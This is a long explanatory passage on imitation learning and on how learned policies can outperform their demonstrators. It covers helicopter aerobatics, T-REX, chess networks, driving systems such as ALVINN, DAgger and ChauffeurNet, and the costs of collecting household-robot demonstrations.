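Given the alignment τ, the program could estimate the intended trajectory with a Kalman smoother, a standard tool for combining noisy measurements with a model of motion. Given the trajectory, it could align each recording by dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition that stretches one sequence to match another. Since it has neither, it estimates the trajectory and the noise levels from the current alignment, aligns the recordings to the new trajectory, and repeats both steps. The procedure is not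 guaranteed to find the best answer, but the team reports that it worked very well.

The drift term corrects errors in position that persist from one moment to the next. A pilot who has wandered a metre to the left will still be to the left a moment later, so averaging neighbouring moments does not remove the error. The program instead estimates a slowly changing drift in position for each flight and subtracts it.

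The team also gave the program advice like that in the 10-metre example. They specified that flips, rolls and tic-tocs should stay in one place and that loops should lie in a vertical plane. The inferred loops were rounder and more regular than the pilot's, although the team had not specified that loops should be round.

### Flying better than the pilot

Oku gave about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre or airshow. The team fed the best, typically about five, into the program, so a person had already removed the worst errors. Teaching a helicopter a new manoeuvre took less than an hour.

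The team also used the aligned flights to build a better physics model. During some aerobatics, the rough model's predictions of vertical acceleration were off by as much as 3g, partly because it left out the air that the helicopter had set in motion. The team fitted a separate model for each stage of the manoeuvre, giving the most weight to data recorded within a second or two of that stage. The controller used a reward that penalised departures from the intended trajectory. Twenty times a second, it recalculated its plan for the next two seconds.

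The helicopter flew the tic-toc on the first attempt. It also flew flips, rolls, loops, fast backward circles and two airshows of more than ten manoeuvres each, without pausing to recover between manoeuvres. On its first run through one airshow, it was typically 3.29 metres from the target trajectory. Adding data from its own flights to the physics model reduced this distance to 1.75 metres.

Oku agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations. Plots of the flights show the computer following the target more consistently than he did. The comparison relies on those plots and his judgement, because the distances in metres measure only how well the controller followed a target that the program had inferred. Some of the improvement came from steadier control and some from a better target, but the experiments do not show how much came from each.

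Abbeel and colleagues also changed demonstrations by hand when they knew what was wrong with them. In an emergency landing without engine power, a pilot lets the rotor spin freely as the helicopter descends, then uses the energy stored in the rotor to slow down just above the ground. The team took Oku's best example of this braking phase and slowed the recording so that it ended with no forward speed. The helicopter then landed 25 times with the engine off, without damage.

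The team had no demonstration of a manoeuvre called chaos, in which the helicopter flips repeatedly on the spot while spinning around its own vertical axis. Pilots consider it one of the hardest manoeuvres to learn. The pilot, Oku, demonstrated only ordinary flips, but the engineers understood how to build chaos from them. They wrote a controller that tilts the rotor as in a flip, whichever way the nose points, and added a constant spin of 320 degrees per second.

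### Learning from ranked failures

The helicopter method works because the pilot nearly succeeds. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* presents T-REX, a method that can start from much worse demonstrations if somebody ranks them. Ordinary IRL fits a reward that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, so the reward also favours the demonstrator's mistakes. T-REX instead fits a reward that gives higher scores to higher-ranked attempts. If the better runs of a walking robot get further, a reward for distance fits the ranking, and it gives an even higher score to a run that goes further than any in the data.

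The team tested this on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained RL agents. Ranking 12 demonstrations takes at most 66 comparisons. For most games, the program cut the recordings into about 6,000 pairs of short clips and labelled the clip from the higher-ranked recording as better. It trained a reward model on these pairs with the same formula Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip. The team hid the on-screen score and number of lives so that the reward model could not use them. An RL algorithm then trained on the learned reward, with no further human input.

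T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The table shows its results for five of them, alongside those of a form of cloning that uses the same recordings.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they overstate typical performance. The Q*bert score was also partly luck. The learned reward predicted the scores of better play poorly, but the policy found a repeatable trick that appeared in no demonstration, which was to lure an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the reward model learned to give high rewards to long games without a clear winner.

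Extrapolation can also fail completely. T-REX scored nothing in Hero, which requires the player to find a way through a maze while pursuing several objectives. When it learned from recordings of novice human players, T-REX far exceeded the best of them in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but fell short in Ms Pacman and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. On simulated robots, nine poor runs of the Hopper, the best of which covered 3.7 units of distance, produced a policy that covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 from training on the true reward. With the four-legged Ant, however, T-REX covered 7 units when the best demonstration had covered 55.

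The rankings in these tests came from the true scores, which a real user would not have. On the Hopper, T-REX still worked with about 15% of the comparisons wrong. The team also paid online workers to compare the Atari recordings. The workers' majority answers were right for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It failed in Enduro, where the workers did little better than chance. For the simulated robots, ranking recordings by when the learning agent made them, with later ones counted as better, usually worked about as well as ranking by score. This suggests that a person's practice sessions could supply a rough ranking without anyone having to judge them, as long as the person keeps improving.

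### A chess network that outplays its teachers

Networks trained by cloning can also outperform their demonstrators without a ranking or a reward. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next character in written records of online chess games. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The networks received neither the rules nor a view of the board, and they lost any game in which they produced no legal move in five tries. In 300 games each against the chess program Stockfish, the first two networks reached ratings of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000.

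The result depends on how the program picks moves. The network gives each possible move a probability, and the program normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature changes the odds, and when it is close to zero, the program almost always takes the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players in the data.

Suppose that in some position weak players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A network that imitates them faithfully also finds the best move 40% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it always picks the most common move, which here is the best one. If instead half the players fall into the same trap and 40% find the best move, the network falls into the trap every time at that temperature. Averaging demonstrations likewise doesn't remove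 a 2-metre error that they all share.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a faithful imitator cannot beat the best demonstrator if every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the answer in every situation. The imitator's expected reward is then the average of the demonstrators' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. They also prove that sampling at a low temperature is enough to beat the best demonstrator in two idealised cases. In one, a single expert chooses correctly apart from random slips. In the other, each of several experts is perfect in some situations and guesses in the rest.

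For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The gain came mostly from avoiding serious mistakes at a few important moments.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The team suggests that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that the same is not true of 1500 and 2000 players. Moves in common positions varied less in the 1500 dataset, but the datasets also differ in player strength, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

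The team describes the effect as error removal and says it is not evidence that a network can find solutions beyond a human expert. Many people play at 1500 or above, so a network at that level is far from exceeding all human records. Researchers have reported a related improvement in strong language models trained on weaker supervisors' answers.

### Rewarding what the demonstrator did not do

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, called imitation learning with double exploration (ILDE). ILDE trains a policy by RL on the sum of three rewards. An imitation reward favours play that a network cannot distinguish from the demonstration. A curiosity reward is high wherever a second network, trained on the demonstration to predict what happens next, is wrong. An exploration bonus favours situations unlike others the policy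 has recently visited.

The team tested ILDE on six Atari games. Each demonstration was a tenth of a recording that ended when the player, an RL agent trained on the real score, lost its first life. The team also trained policies with some of the rewards left out:

| Rewards used | Average score relative to the demonstrator | Games in which the policy beat the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
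| Imitation and exploration bonus | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Imitation and curiosity | 3.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Curiosity only | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| Curiosity and exploration bonus | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| All three (ILDE) | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

Most of the improvement comes from curiosity, and adding the imitation reward to it lowered the average. The demonstration matters because it trains the network that determines what counts as surprising, but it provides little information to the policy about what the player was trying to achieve. Results also varied greatly between runs. In Star Gunner, ILDE averaged 25,361 points, compared with the demonstrator's 22,495, with a standard deviation of 38,557 over ten runs.

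Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ILDE assumes a task in which seeking novelty also earns reward. Many Atari games meet this assumption, because a player who survives and advances keeps seeing new things. ILDE's advantage over the other methods was smaller on simulated robots. ILDE would be poorly suited to a steady hover, because hovering well produces almost the same observations from one moment to the next, while a crash would produce many new ones.

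### When demonstrations set the limit

Welte and Rayyes express a common view of supervised imitation when they call demonstrations "an upper bound that the policy cannot exceed". They argue that a policy can do better only if training can improve a measure of its performance. This is a good rule of thumb. In the Atari tests of T-REX, cloning scored below the average demonstration in every game. With as few recordings as these tests used, distribution shift can keep a clone well below the limit.

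A clone can outperform all of its demonstrators. The chess networks are clones, trained without any measure of performance, and two of them outplayed everyone in their data. A clone is certain not to beat its best demonstrator only if it reproduces the demonstrators' choices in the same proportions and they all contribute equally in every situation. If the data mostly shows players in positions they handle well, even faithful imitation might beat each of them, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

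Which methods can overcome the limit depends on what the demonstrators get wrong. Voting or averaging helps when their errors differ, and the helicopter method also needs most attempts to come close to the goal. If a beginner crashes during every flip, the trajectory that best fits the recordings will probably end in a crash too. A curiosity reward would not help either, because crashing is one of the easiest ways to produce something new. Ranking the attempts might help if a trustworthy judge can say which came closest to a flip and the policy can practise in a simulator.

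## Driving: dangerous and rare situations that good drivers do not demonstrate

Driving is easy to demonstrate because a car can record its driver's steering on any ordinary trip. But a good driver rarely drifts towards the kerb or comes close to a crash, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

### A van that learned in five minutes

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University ran into this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van. His 1988 paper, *ALVINN*, describes how he trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The pictures showed the road in many positions, so the network also learned what to do when the van was off centre. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood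 at half a metre per second.

Generating the training pictures took about six hours of computing, and they did not always resemble real roads. A network trained on gentle curves had trouble with a sharp one. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1991) therefore switched to training the network to imitate a human driver. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network learned to match each camera image with the person's steering. But a person who stays in the middle of the road never shows how to return there after drifting away. Pomerleau had already warned in 1988 that the network would need examples of such recoveries.

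He solved this with a program that shifted each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van seemed to be up to 1.75 metres from its real position. The program moved nearby parts of the road more than distant ones to keep the perspective correct.

The program also corrected the steering for each new image. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* gives the rule for a version that also rotated the images. The corrected steering brings the van back to the point the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead. If that point is 10 metres straight ahead and the altered image puts the van 1 metre too far to the right, the network learns to aim about 6 degrees to the left. Each moment of driving produced 15 examples, 14 of which no driver had demonstrated. The trained network could follow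 new stretches of road at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

This works because geometry determines the correct steering when the van is off centre. But shifting a picture of an empty road cannot add a passing car, and a network that saw few or no passing cars during a training run could drive erratically when one appeared. In *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, Pomerleau (1992) modelled the appearance of such rare events and added them to the training data. After training on two miles of highway, a network drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

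Shifting the images also leaves misleading clues in place. One network learned to follow a dirt road with a ditch on the right. When it drove the other way, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side. The network had relied on the ditch more than on the road, and every shifted image still had the ditch on the right.

### How one error can spoil a whole drive

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from a clone's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. A task has T steps, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the step went completely wrong. The error rate e is the average probability that the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's in the situations that the demonstrator reaches.

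Until its first error, the clone is in those same situations. Afterwards it may be somewhere the demonstrator never went, where e says nothing about its behaviour. In the worst case, every step from the error onwards costs 1. If eₜ is the probability of an error at step t, the expected extra cost is therefore at most

Σ eₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ eₜ = e · T²

because one error can spoil at most T steps and the probabilities eₜ add up to e · T.

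With e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 1,000 steps, which is the whole task. A clone that always gets only the first step wrong has an average error rate of 0.001, but it can lose the whole task because that one error may ruin everything that follows. If the errors are spread evenly instead, the clone has a 63% chance of making at least one. If the first error always ruins the rest, the clone loses about 368 steps on average, even though it agrees with the demonstrator 99.9% of the time.

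Errors do much less harm if the learner can recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proves that the extra loss is then at most u · e · T, where u is the most that a single wrong action could add if the demonstrator took over immediately. With u = 1, the loss in the example is one step instead of 1,000. But e must now be the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. A clone trained on careful driving may have a low error rate in the recordings but a high one at the edge of the road.

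### DAgger: labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to reduce errors in the learner's own situations. It works as follows:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and a program clones the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, and the program records the situations it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
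3. The demonstrator labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken there.
4. The program adds the labelled situations to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 several times and keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can take some of the actions in step 2. Otherwise a poor learner may spend most of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

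The team tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space and has no barriers. A person supplied the correct steering for about 1,000 images per lap. Cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstrations, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after 15.

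In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The policy trained to imitate it often got stuck against obstacles because the demonstrations included no examples of getting free. DAgger supplied those examples, and the resulting policy travelled about 3,000 of a possible 4,200 to 4,300 units per stage.

A kart that falls off the track reappears in the middle of it, but on a public road, step 2 would let an unfinished policy make its mistakes among other people. A safety driver could intervene, but that would cut short the situations DAgger needs to record.

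Labelling is also laborious. Fifteen rounds of the kart game require about 15,000 labels, and the labeller has to choose the steering for a vehicle that does not respond to it, whereas people usually steer by watching how the car reacts and adjusting. Labelling recordings afterwards removes the time pressure, but the unfinished policy still has to drive. Household robots move slowly, so their operators can more easily step in and correct a mistake.

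### When cloning is enough

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra acknowledge that live access to a demonstrator can be "costly or infeasible" and question whether it is always necessary. They prove that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if it uses the usual log-probability loss.

Their proof counts whole drives instead of single steps. If a clone differs from the demonstrator at any point in only 1% of drives, it can lose at most 1% of the total reward, even if those drives go as badly as possible. The share of drives with an error depends on the number of demonstrations and on how many different policies the training has to choose between. It does not have to grow with the length of the drive. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected shortfall in reward is at most

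8R · log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the highest possible total reward, N is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of demonstrations and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a 5% risk, the clone loses at most 1.4% of the reward. If each step can earn 1, that is 14 steps out of 1,000 or 140 out of 10,000, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the task.

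This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which assumes the worst arrangement of errors for a given error rate, such as a single error at the start of every drive. Foster and colleagues show that enough demonstrations make that arrangement unlikely.

The guarantee requires that the same network make the decisions throughout the task, which is normal practice, and that it be able to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. If the demonstrator's actions vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length, and in the worst case live labelling does not help.

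Human drivers are unlikely to meet these last two conditions, because they react to things the sensors miss and do not steer the same way on every trip. In the team's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the demonstrators were RL agents, and the clones did as well or better on longer tasks.

### Steering angles never match exactly

A network can reproduce a chess move exactly, but its steering angle will almost always differ slightly from the driver's, so a guarantee based on how often the two agree exactly is useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for some tasks, the error during an execution of T steps can be about 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the demonstrator's own situations, until the error reaches a cap. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for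 200.

This can happen even in a system where a disturbance dies away quickly if nobody interferes. The proof uses two such systems, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which one it is in. Each system has a demonstrator whose corrections keep it steady but would make the other system swing further and further. The clone has to copy corrections to match the demonstrator, and it may copy the wrong ones. When the team simulated a task of this kind, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

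The result applies to every method that learns only from recordings, including IRL, as long as the resulting policy responds smoothly to the current situation, has no memory, and adds at most a fixed amount of randomness. It does not always hold for more complex policies. In the simulation, errors grew less when the policy chose several actions at once and carried them out before observing the situation again.

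Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. ALVINN's shifted images can be seen as an early way to create that spread artificially.

The theorem shows that exponential growth is possible but not that it is typical. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, yet its clones did not get worse on longer tasks. Driving is harder in one respect, because a car's position in its lane does not correct itself. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and pointing 1 degree off course moves 35 centimetres sideways every second until somebody steers. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis still listed distribution shift among the field's longstanding challenges in 2025.

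### Waymo's invented mistakes

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tried cloning with far more data than Pomerleau had. Working with Waymo, a self-driving car developer, they trained a network on recordings equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. The network received a simplified overhead map showing the road, the traffic lights and a box for each road user, and it predicted the car's path for the next two seconds. Other software interpreted the sensor data and turned the path into steering and acceleration. Even with this help, the network sometimes got stuck behind a parked car or drove into it.

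Giving the network the car's recent movements caused some of the trouble. In the recordings, a car about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so a network can learn to stop only when the car is slowing. When it drives by itself, it never starts to slow and drives past the sign without stopping. The team removed the past movements from half of the training examples, which forced the network to use the sign.

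The team then created artificial examples of driving mistakes. A program took a short stretch of a recorded drive, moved the car's midpoint position by up to half a metre in each direction, and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees. It then drew a smooth path from the original start through the new midpoint to the original end, so the second half showed the car recovering. As with ALVINN, this method produced examples of recovery without anyone having to drive badly.

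Some of these invented paths hit other cars or left the road. The team kept them deliberately but did not want the network to copy them, so it added penalties for any overlap between the car's predicted position and other road users or off-road areas. These penalties would have had little effect with the original recordings alone, which contained no collisions. In the final version, the team also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples to give the penalties and other added losses more influence.

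The team compared the versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation:

| Training | Hit a parked car | Recovered after starting off course |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | About half | None |
| Invented mistakes added | About half | About half |
| Penalties also added | About half | About half |
| Penalties, with half the weight on imitation | About half | All |
| Penalties, with imitation switched off for half the examples | 10% | All |

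Training on invented recoveries helped the car return to its lane but was not enough to teach it to avoid a parked car. The final version's remaining collisions may have been unavoidable, because the car sometimes started too fast to steer around the obstacle. The version with half the weight on imitation did better at coming up behind a slow car, where the final version twice tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. Each test had only 20 variations, so small differences between versions mean little.

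The plain clone predicted the human driver's path more accurately than the final version did but drove much worse, so a developer who chose between them by prediction accuracy would have picked the wrong one. The prediction test always started from situations the human had reached, so it could not measure what the clone would do after its own mistakes.

The final version also drove a real car and handled turns and stop signs. Bansal and colleagues said it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. It could not make U-turns and was sometimes too aggressive in unfamiliar situations. They expected that merging and other highly interactive situations might require RL in a simulator.

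### Practising what nobody should demonstrate

A policy can practise dangerous situations in a simulator, where crashes are harmless. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers combined cloning with RL in simulation to train a policy on more than 100,000 miles of human city driving. The RL used a simple reward that penalised collisions and leaving the road. The researchers grouped the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest ones, adding RL reduced failures by more than 38%.

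*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), by a team at Apple, used no human driving data and instead trained a policy by RL in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself. The policy practised for 1.6 billion kilometres, and the simulator could produce 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, including tests based on recorded traffic with human drivers. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

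Self-play suits rare events because untrained drivers constantly get in each other's way. The policy encounters thousands of near-collisions without anyone having to anticipate them, whereas Pomerleau had to model passing cars himself. But both studies measured safety in simulation, so their figures depend on how closely the simulator resembles a real road.

### What the simulator and the reward must get right

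A simulator has to reproduce the car's physics, especially near the car's limits. If the simulated car stops in 30 metres and the real one needs 40 on a wet road, the policy will learn to follow too closely. The simulator should also reproduce sensor failures. If it always gives the policy the exact position of every pedestrian, training won't reward the policy for slowing down when a parked van blocks its view.

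Other road users are harder to simulate. In ChauffeurNet's tests on recorded drives, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. If the car brakes earlier than the human driver did, a recorded vehicle may hit it from behind, although a real driver would slow down. Simulated drivers that always give way cause the opposite problem, because the policy learns that it can safely push in. Bansal and colleagues noted that practising interactive situations such as merging would require simulating human road users, which was still an area of research.

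The reward has to balance safety against progress, since a car that only has to avoid collisions can stay parked. Suppose a designer gives 1 point per kilometre and takes away 1,000 points per collision. A careful policy drives 10,000 kilometres with one collision and scores 9,000 points. In the same time, an aggressive policy drives 12,000 kilometres with two collisions and scores 10,000, so RL will favour the aggressive one. The careful policy scores higher only if the penalty is above 2,000 points. The designer has to choose this penalty and also decide how much to reward smooth braking, keeping to the lane and leaving room for cyclists. An extremely large penalty would prevent the aggressive driving but might produce a car that never joins a busy road.

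Human driving data already contain many of these compromises, such as how large a gap people accept when they merge, how closely they pass cyclists, and how they edge forward to signal that they intend to go. Other road users rely on these habits to predict what a car will do. Policies trained only with copies of themselves might settle on different habits. Two copies could learn to pass each other at speed with 20 centimetres to spare, because each has learned that the other will keep to its path. A human driver facing the same car might brake or swerve.

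This is a good argument for keeping human data, but it doesn't prove that self-play produces strange driving. The self-play team compared its policy with human references and found its driving realistic. Many human habits may arise simply because drivers want to arrive soon and avoid collisions, and simulated drivers can have the same incentives. Conventions that differ between places, such as what a flash of the headlights means, are less likely to emerge this way because the physics of driving doesn't determine them.

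## Household robots: the cost of demonstrating by remote control

Most people can fold a shirt or put a mug under a coffee machine, and nobody gets hurt if it goes wrong, but these tasks are hard to record in a form that a robot can copy. People do not do their housework through robot arms, so somebody has to make each recording on purpose.

### Steering a robot through the chores

The usual way to make these recordings is teleoperation, which Potter (2026) describes in *How to Train Your Robot*. A person uses controls connected to the robot to move it through a task, while a computer stores the robot's state and the camera images at each moment as training data for cloning. Because the robot itself made every recorded movement, the data closely match what it can do.

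Potter mentions huge data-collection factories where people's only job is to steer robots through tasks. Operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate handling hard to record. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. Accidents happen when operators forget that they are controlling a robot and suddenly move in a way that it cannot handle.

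Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, report the labour needed to record demonstrations on two-armed robots whose hands have many joints. Each session occupied two people and needed a trained operator. One person-hour produced 38 demonstrations and 14 minutes of footage, so a demonstration of about 22 seconds took 95 seconds of labour. The robot was recording for slightly less than half of each session. The rest presumably went on putting objects back and preparing the next attempt.

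The controls also determine which skills an operator can record. In *OpenHLM*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of controls for the Unitree G1 humanoid. With two of them, the operator guides the robot's head, hands and walking direction, and software works out the leg movements. Neither let the operator press a bin's pedal with the robot's foot. With the third, the operator wears motion-capture equipment, and software maps their whole-body movements onto the robot. Policies trained to imitate 40 of these demonstrations per task made 80% to 87% of the possible progress on each of the three test tasks, including the pedal bin.

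### No ready stock of robot data

Developers of language models had a head start because people had already written the training data. Potter notes that OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. Nobody has to supply answers for this text, because the model predicts how a passage continues and the rest of the passage shows whether it was right. There is no comparable public stock of robot data. The internet has plenty of videos of people cooking and cleaning, but they contain no motor commands.

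Even so, robot datasets have become large. *Real2Sem2Real* (Strong, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers pretrain vision-language-action models on more than a million robot trajectories. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. If each trajectory lasted 30 seconds, a million would total about 8,300 hours, or just under a year of continuous movement. By comparison, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,700 years to read GPT-3's training text.

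A robot trained on a year of movement may also have seen little of what it will meet in a particular home. Strong and colleagues point out that even hundreds of demonstrations with one object do not carry over well to other objects of the same type. A policy that has learned to lift one mug by its handle may miss the handle on a mug of a different shape.

### Tasks multiplied by objects and rooms

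*DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of teleoperation at $290 per hour of usable data, including collection and processing. At that rate, a 30-second demonstration costs $2.42.

Teaching a household robot 300 tasks with 100 demonstrations each would take 30,000 demonstrations, or 250 hours of data, and cost $72,500. Repeating everything with ten versions of each object would raise the cost to $725,000, and repeating all of that in 20 different kitchens would raise it to $14.5 million. The cost per teleoperated demonstration falls little as the number grows, because the ten-thousandth takes about as much of an operator's time as the hundredth.

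A policy that can apply what it learned in one kitchen to another needs fewer demonstrations than one that needs separate demonstrations for every combination. How many fewer depends on the task and the model, so developers have to find out by testing.

Even a single task can require demonstrations of many combinations. In one of the OpenHLM experiments, the robot had to fetch two fruits named in the instruction, one from a low table and one from a higher table, and put them in containers on a tall shelf. Five kinds of fruit make 20 ordered pairs. The team recorded six demonstrations of each pair, 120 in total, which took 2.7 hours. Ten kinds of fruit would make 90 pairs, and the same procedure would take about 12 hours.

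The team then tried a mixture with less teleoperation. It kept the teleoperated demonstrations for the six pairs that used only three of the fruits. For the other 14 pairs, people did the handling themselves with hand-held grippers and body trackers, without a robot. Total recording time fell to 1.1 hours. The robot made 87.5% of the possible progress, compared with 97.5% when all the demonstrations were teleoperated. Two other humanoid models, trained on a full set of 120 teleoperated demonstrations, reached only 49% and 58%, so the choice of model and controls mattered at least as much as the amount of data.

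### Letting a program give the demonstration

DemoFoundry replaces the operator with a coding agent, a language model that writes and tests programs. The process has four steps:

1. The agent, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, builds a simulated copy of the relevant objects from a picture of the scene.
2. It writes a program that makes a simulated robot perform the task, runs it, and corrects the code until the task succeeds.
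3. The system runs the finished program with the objects in many random positions and discards the failures.
4. A video model turns the simulator's plain images into realistic ones.

The simulator records every movement of the robot, so each realistic video comes with the matching commands. Writing the program costs about $9 per task, and the computing for each demonstration costs about $0.765. For N demonstrations of one task, the average cost in dollars is therefore

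C(N) = 9/N + 0.765

With five demonstrations the average is $2.57, slightly more than the $2.42 for teleoperation. With six it is $2.27, and with 100 it is about $0.86.

Wang and colleagues tested whether robots learn from cheap demonstrations, using a real two-armed robot that had to put a can on a tray, stack blocks and put a pen in a holder. They fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, separately for each task. The table combines the success rates, each from 90 trials, with the cost of the data at the paper's prices.

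| Demonstrations per task | Cost per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 teleoperated | $121 | 62% |
| 25 generated | $28 | 42% |
| 50 generated | $47 | 60% |
| 100 generated | $86 | 78% |
| 200 generated | $162 | 86% |

One hundred generated demonstrations thus cost less than 50 teleoperated ones and worked better. The team did not train a policy on 100 or 200 teleoperated demonstrations, which might have done better still. Combining 50 teleoperated demonstrations with 100 generated ones also helped, and the robot succeeded in 82% of trials.

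Success fell from 60% to 28% when the team trained the policy on the same 50 simulated runs per task but with the simulator's plain images instead of the realistic ones.

The costs are estimates. The $290 comes from a web page by the Robotics Center of Silicon Valley, and the team assumed the computing time per demonstration instead of measuring it. The formula also leaves out the cost of training the video model. The team trained that model on 1,884 pairs of real and simulated videos, built from four public collections of robot recordings. DemoFoundry needs no new demonstrations of the task, but it depends on recordings that other teams had already paid for.

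Even if a language model can write a program that does the job in simulation, a trained policy is still needed for a real robot, because the program can read each object's exact position from the simulator. A real robot has to estimate those positions from camera images, often while its own arm blocks the view. Training on the generated videos teaches the policy to act on camera images alone.

### Cheaper in bulk

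In *DREAM* (2026), Sato, Matsushima and colleagues used software to generate demonstrations. A person films the workspace for about a minute and types an instruction, such as "put the blue block into the red bowl". The system builds a simulated copy of the scene, and a language model translates the instruction into a formal goal by choosing from a fixed list of conditions, such as one object being on another. Planning software then works out the grasps and movements. After recording 50 planned demonstrations, the system produces more by moving the objects and adapting the recorded movements to their new positions. It rejects about two thirds of these variations because they fail the task or look physically implausible.

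The first new demonstration was ready after 36 minutes for the block task and 95 minutes for a longer task, in which the robot put a banana and a peach on a plate. Most of that time was spent on planning, which succeeded every time on the block task but only 62% of the time on the fruit task. Each further demonstration took a few seconds, and generation became quicker overall than teleoperation after 73 demonstrations of the block task and 168 of the fruit task.

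With the same number of demonstrations, the teleoperated ones were worth more. The generated movements often included needless wrist rotations and small detours. Sato and colleagues made up for this with quantity, comparing 1,000 generated demonstrations with 100 teleoperated ones. They fine-tuned π0.5 and a smaller model, SmolVLA, on each set:

| Task and model | 100 teleoperated | 1,000 generated |
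|---|---|---|
| Block, π0.5 | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Block, SmolVLA | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Fruit, π0.5 | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Fruit, SmolVLA | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The generated data did better in three of the four comparisons, but by only one trial each time, which suggests that the two datasets worked about equally well for π0.5. Equal performance is still useful because a person has to scan, calibrate and give an instruction only once, however many demonstrations the system makes.

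DREAM works for rigid objects on a table where nothing else moves. Homes also have plenty of cupboard doors, laundry and power cables, which are harder to simulate.

### Filming people instead of robots

People can also demonstrate a task with their own hands in front of a camera. Lee and colleagues recorded 214 such demonstrations per person-hour, compared with 38 by teleoperation. Filming takes one person instead of two, and people work faster with their own hands.

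The team used a series of networks to convert the film into robot demonstrations. An image model redraws selected frames with robot arms and hands in place of the person's. A video model fills in the movement between those frames, following a skeleton of the person's hand. Another network then uses pairs of frames from the new video to estimate which commands would have moved the robot from one to the other.

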